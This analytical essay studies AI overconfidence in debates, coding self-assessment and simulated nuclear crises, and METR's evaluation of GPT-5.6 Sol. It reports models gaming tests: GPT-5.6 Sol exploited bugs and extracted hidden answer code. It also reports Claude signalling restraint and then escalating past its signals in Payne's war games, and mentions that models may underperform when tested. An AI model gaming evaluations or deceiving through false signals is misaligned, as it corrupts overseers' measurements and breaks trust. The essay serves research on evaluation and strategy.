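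One side of a debate wins and the other loses, so the average chance of winning is 50 per cent. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both sides' final bets were above 75.

Prasad and Nguyen overstate the case when they call that last result a logical impossibility. Two poker players can each have good reason to expect to win, because each sees only their own cards. The debaters were in a similar position, since each had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. But if debaters judge their chances correctly, their average estimate over many debates cannot exceed 50 per cent, even with private information. The high average is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than any single pair of bets.

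The condition for a failed deal shows roughly how much this would matter in bargaining. If two sides each claim a 72.9 per cent chance of winning, their claims add up to about 146 per cent. With a stake of 100, they can reach a deal only if fighting would destroy at least 46 of it. At 83.3 per cent each, the figure rises to 67. If both sides claim more than 75 per cent, fighting would have to destroy over half the stake for a deal to be possible.

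Prasad and Nguyen also ran three sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable, and in one set they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent. The table shows the average bets and how high the joint costs of fighting would have to be for a deal to be possible at those levels of confidence.

| Opponent | Opening bet | Closing bet | Joint costs needed, opening | Joint costs needed, closing |
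|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 | 46 | 67 |
| A copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 28 | 50 |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 27 | 48 |
| A copy, with the 50 per cent chance stated | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0 | 14 |

Stating the odds brought the models' opening bets close to those odds, which lends some support to giving both sides a single forecast. But the bets still rose during the debate, so models that accept a forecast at the start may move away from it as they argue.

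This is the reverse of the sequential assessment model, in which the weaker animal's estimate tends to fall below the giving-up line as evidence builds up. By the hawk-dove rule for withdrawal, a contestant that puts its chance of winning at 72.9 per cent should leave only if the harm from losing would be more than 2.7 times the value of the prize. At 83.3 per cent, the harm would have to be more than about five times the value of the prize.

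A bet is an imperfect measure of belief. At even odds, a gambler who thinks the chance of winning is 60 per cent, and who cares only about the average gain, should stake everything. Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts, which might have encouraged high numbers. But the models bet 50.0 on average when they knew they had an even chance of winning, so they seem to have treated the number mainly as a probability.

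Making the bets public gave models a chance to bluff by overstating their confidence, but average opening bets hardly changed. When a model's private notes included a numerical estimate, its bet disagreed with that estimate in 20.4 per cent of cases if bets were public and 17.6 per cent if they were private.

When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider explicitly why the opponent might win, confidence rose less than in the ordinary debates, with the average bet going from 67.0 to 70.1. The models were still overconfident, but less so. People are overconfident too. In an earlier study, American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 per cent on average, although their individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

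The debates cannot show whether stronger debaters were more confident than weaker ones, because the verdicts were inconsistent. In Prasad and Nguyen's jury of AI models, judges disagreed with each other, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. Whether confidence rises with strength matters for bargaining. If every model overstated its chance by 20 points, a mediator could subtract 20 from each claim, but this correction would be of little use if the claims contained no information about strength.

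### Predicting success at a task

Programming tasks suit that question better, because a test can show whether the model succeeded. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave GPT, Claude and Llama models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before each attempt. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, a trend that did not appear among the GPT or Llama models.

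In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in turn. The model could see the results of earlier contracts. It earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do the next one, and they repeated the experiment with 512 sequences of contracts.

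When a contract's possible gain and loss are equal, a model should accept it if the chance of success is above one half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, with some extra caution, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth contract, it accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

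The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective. Suppose a model can do five tasks out of ten, and four of those are among the five it is most confident about. If it accepts all ten, it earns $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the five it is most confident about, it earns $4 and loses $1, although it is no better at telling the tasks apart. This resembles the loser effect in animals, since repeated failure made the models more cautious without making them less capable. Even so, after failing about half the time, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

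The third experiment most closely resembles learning during a fight. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 499 longer software problems. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a program, and estimated its chance of eventual success after each one. As the work went on, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

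The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail. Their estimates therefore became more informative at first and less informative later. An animal with this pattern would learn something about its rival in the first few exchanges, then grow surer of winning while it lost. Several Sonnet models distinguished successes from failures much better when they reviewed their finished answers, but a contestant that reaches the right estimate only after the fight can't use it to withdraw early.

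These experiments have no opponent, so they test how well a model knows its own ability, not how well it compares itself with a rival. The first two also prevented models from reasoning privately before estimating, so that they couldn't solve the task first. Barkan and colleagues relied on stated confidence, though it strongly predicted which contracts the models accepted.

### Signals and forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

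In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 head-to-head games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a dispute over territory. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an action of its own and then chose one, which did not have to match the announcement.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at once. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

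Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. The table also shows how far the models' forecasts were from what their rivals did.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Action more aggressive than signal | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| Action less aggressive than signal | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
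| Average size of forecast error | 97 points | 85 points | 149 points |
| Average bias in forecasts | 43 points too low | 6 points too high | 55 points too high |

Gemini was the model that most often acted less aggressively than it had signalled, which is the nearest equivalent to a mantis shrimp's bluff. Claude more often went further than it had signalled. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent of the time at high levels. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

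Some of that pattern may come from how Payne measured it. The conventional options all lie between 3 and 100, so a model that announced military exercises (40) and then struck deep inside enemy territory (90) would count as having kept its word. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so almost any difference between signal and action counts as a mismatch. Payne also grouped the results by the action Claude took, and an action near the top of the scale leaves more room for the signal to be lower than higher.

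The signals also differed from an animal's threat in their timing. By Payne's account, a rival saw a signal only after both sides had committed to their actions. A newly moulted mantis shrimp can scare off a rival with a false display, but a model's false signal came too late to do that on the same turn. It could still affect the model's reputation on later turns.

The models forecast their rivals' behaviour. Each model received a comparison of its conventional and nuclear forces with the other side's, so it did not have to estimate their relative RHP. It did have to judge how far the rival was willing to go, and the models sometimes got this badly wrong. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and expected GPT-5.2 to do no more than demonstrate a nuclear weapon, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

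GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak of escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Rivals that had seen its earlier restraint predicted more restraint.

In the deadline scenarios, a losing side had little to gain by yielding, much like a male fig wasp. In one scenario, the side that held more territory on the last turn would take all of a mineral deposit, and in another, defeat would destroy the country's political system. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

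### Why no model yielded

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action the models took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of actions). Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

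The scenarios gave strong reasons not to yield. One stated that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another that a declining power would face challenges around the world. A model that took these prompts at face value was in much the same position as an animal that loses as much by leaving as by being defeated. The 30 options did not include an offer to divide the territory, so the games do not show whether the models would have accepted a share that matched their odds.

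Refusing to concede did not always lead to nuclear war. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Rivals seldom backed down after a threat. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). After an action at or above the level of limited nuclear use, the rate was 18 per cent according to the main text of his paper, but 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix. To tell whether threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated when not threatened.

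Payne describes 21 games as enough to identify major patterns but too few for firm statistical conclusions about all of them, and he expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), published about six months later, tests frontier models in scenarios that include escalation and arms control. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) has models play five simpler games, including Chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. Neither player is stronger in standard Chicken, so the game can show whether a model gives way but not whether it can recognise a stronger rival.

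### Measurement by an outsider

If agents misjudge their own chances, an outsider could measure their strength for them. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model newer than those in the debates, the programming experiments and Payne's games. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

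GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task did not allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
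|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the test can measure reliably. METR instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of the best existing models.

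METR, the outside evaluator, was not completely independent either. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A model may also understate its ability when tested.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense when testing whether a model can do its assigned task. But a fight between AI agents might have no rule against cheating. An agent that can find flaws in a test may also be able to find them in a rival's systems, so a forecast of the fight should probably count some of that ability as strength.

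The choice of scoring could therefore become part of the dispute. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol faced a rival with a time horizon of 20 hours, and each side's chance of winning was proportional to its horizon. Time horizons measure coding ability and may be a poor guide to who would win. On this assumption, though, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance would be 36 per cent if cheating counted as failure and at least 93 per cent if it counted as success. If each side insisted on the method that favoured it, GPT-5.6 Sol would claim a 93 per cent chance and its rival 64 per cent. With a stake of 100, they could then reach a deal only if fighting would cost them at least 57 between them.
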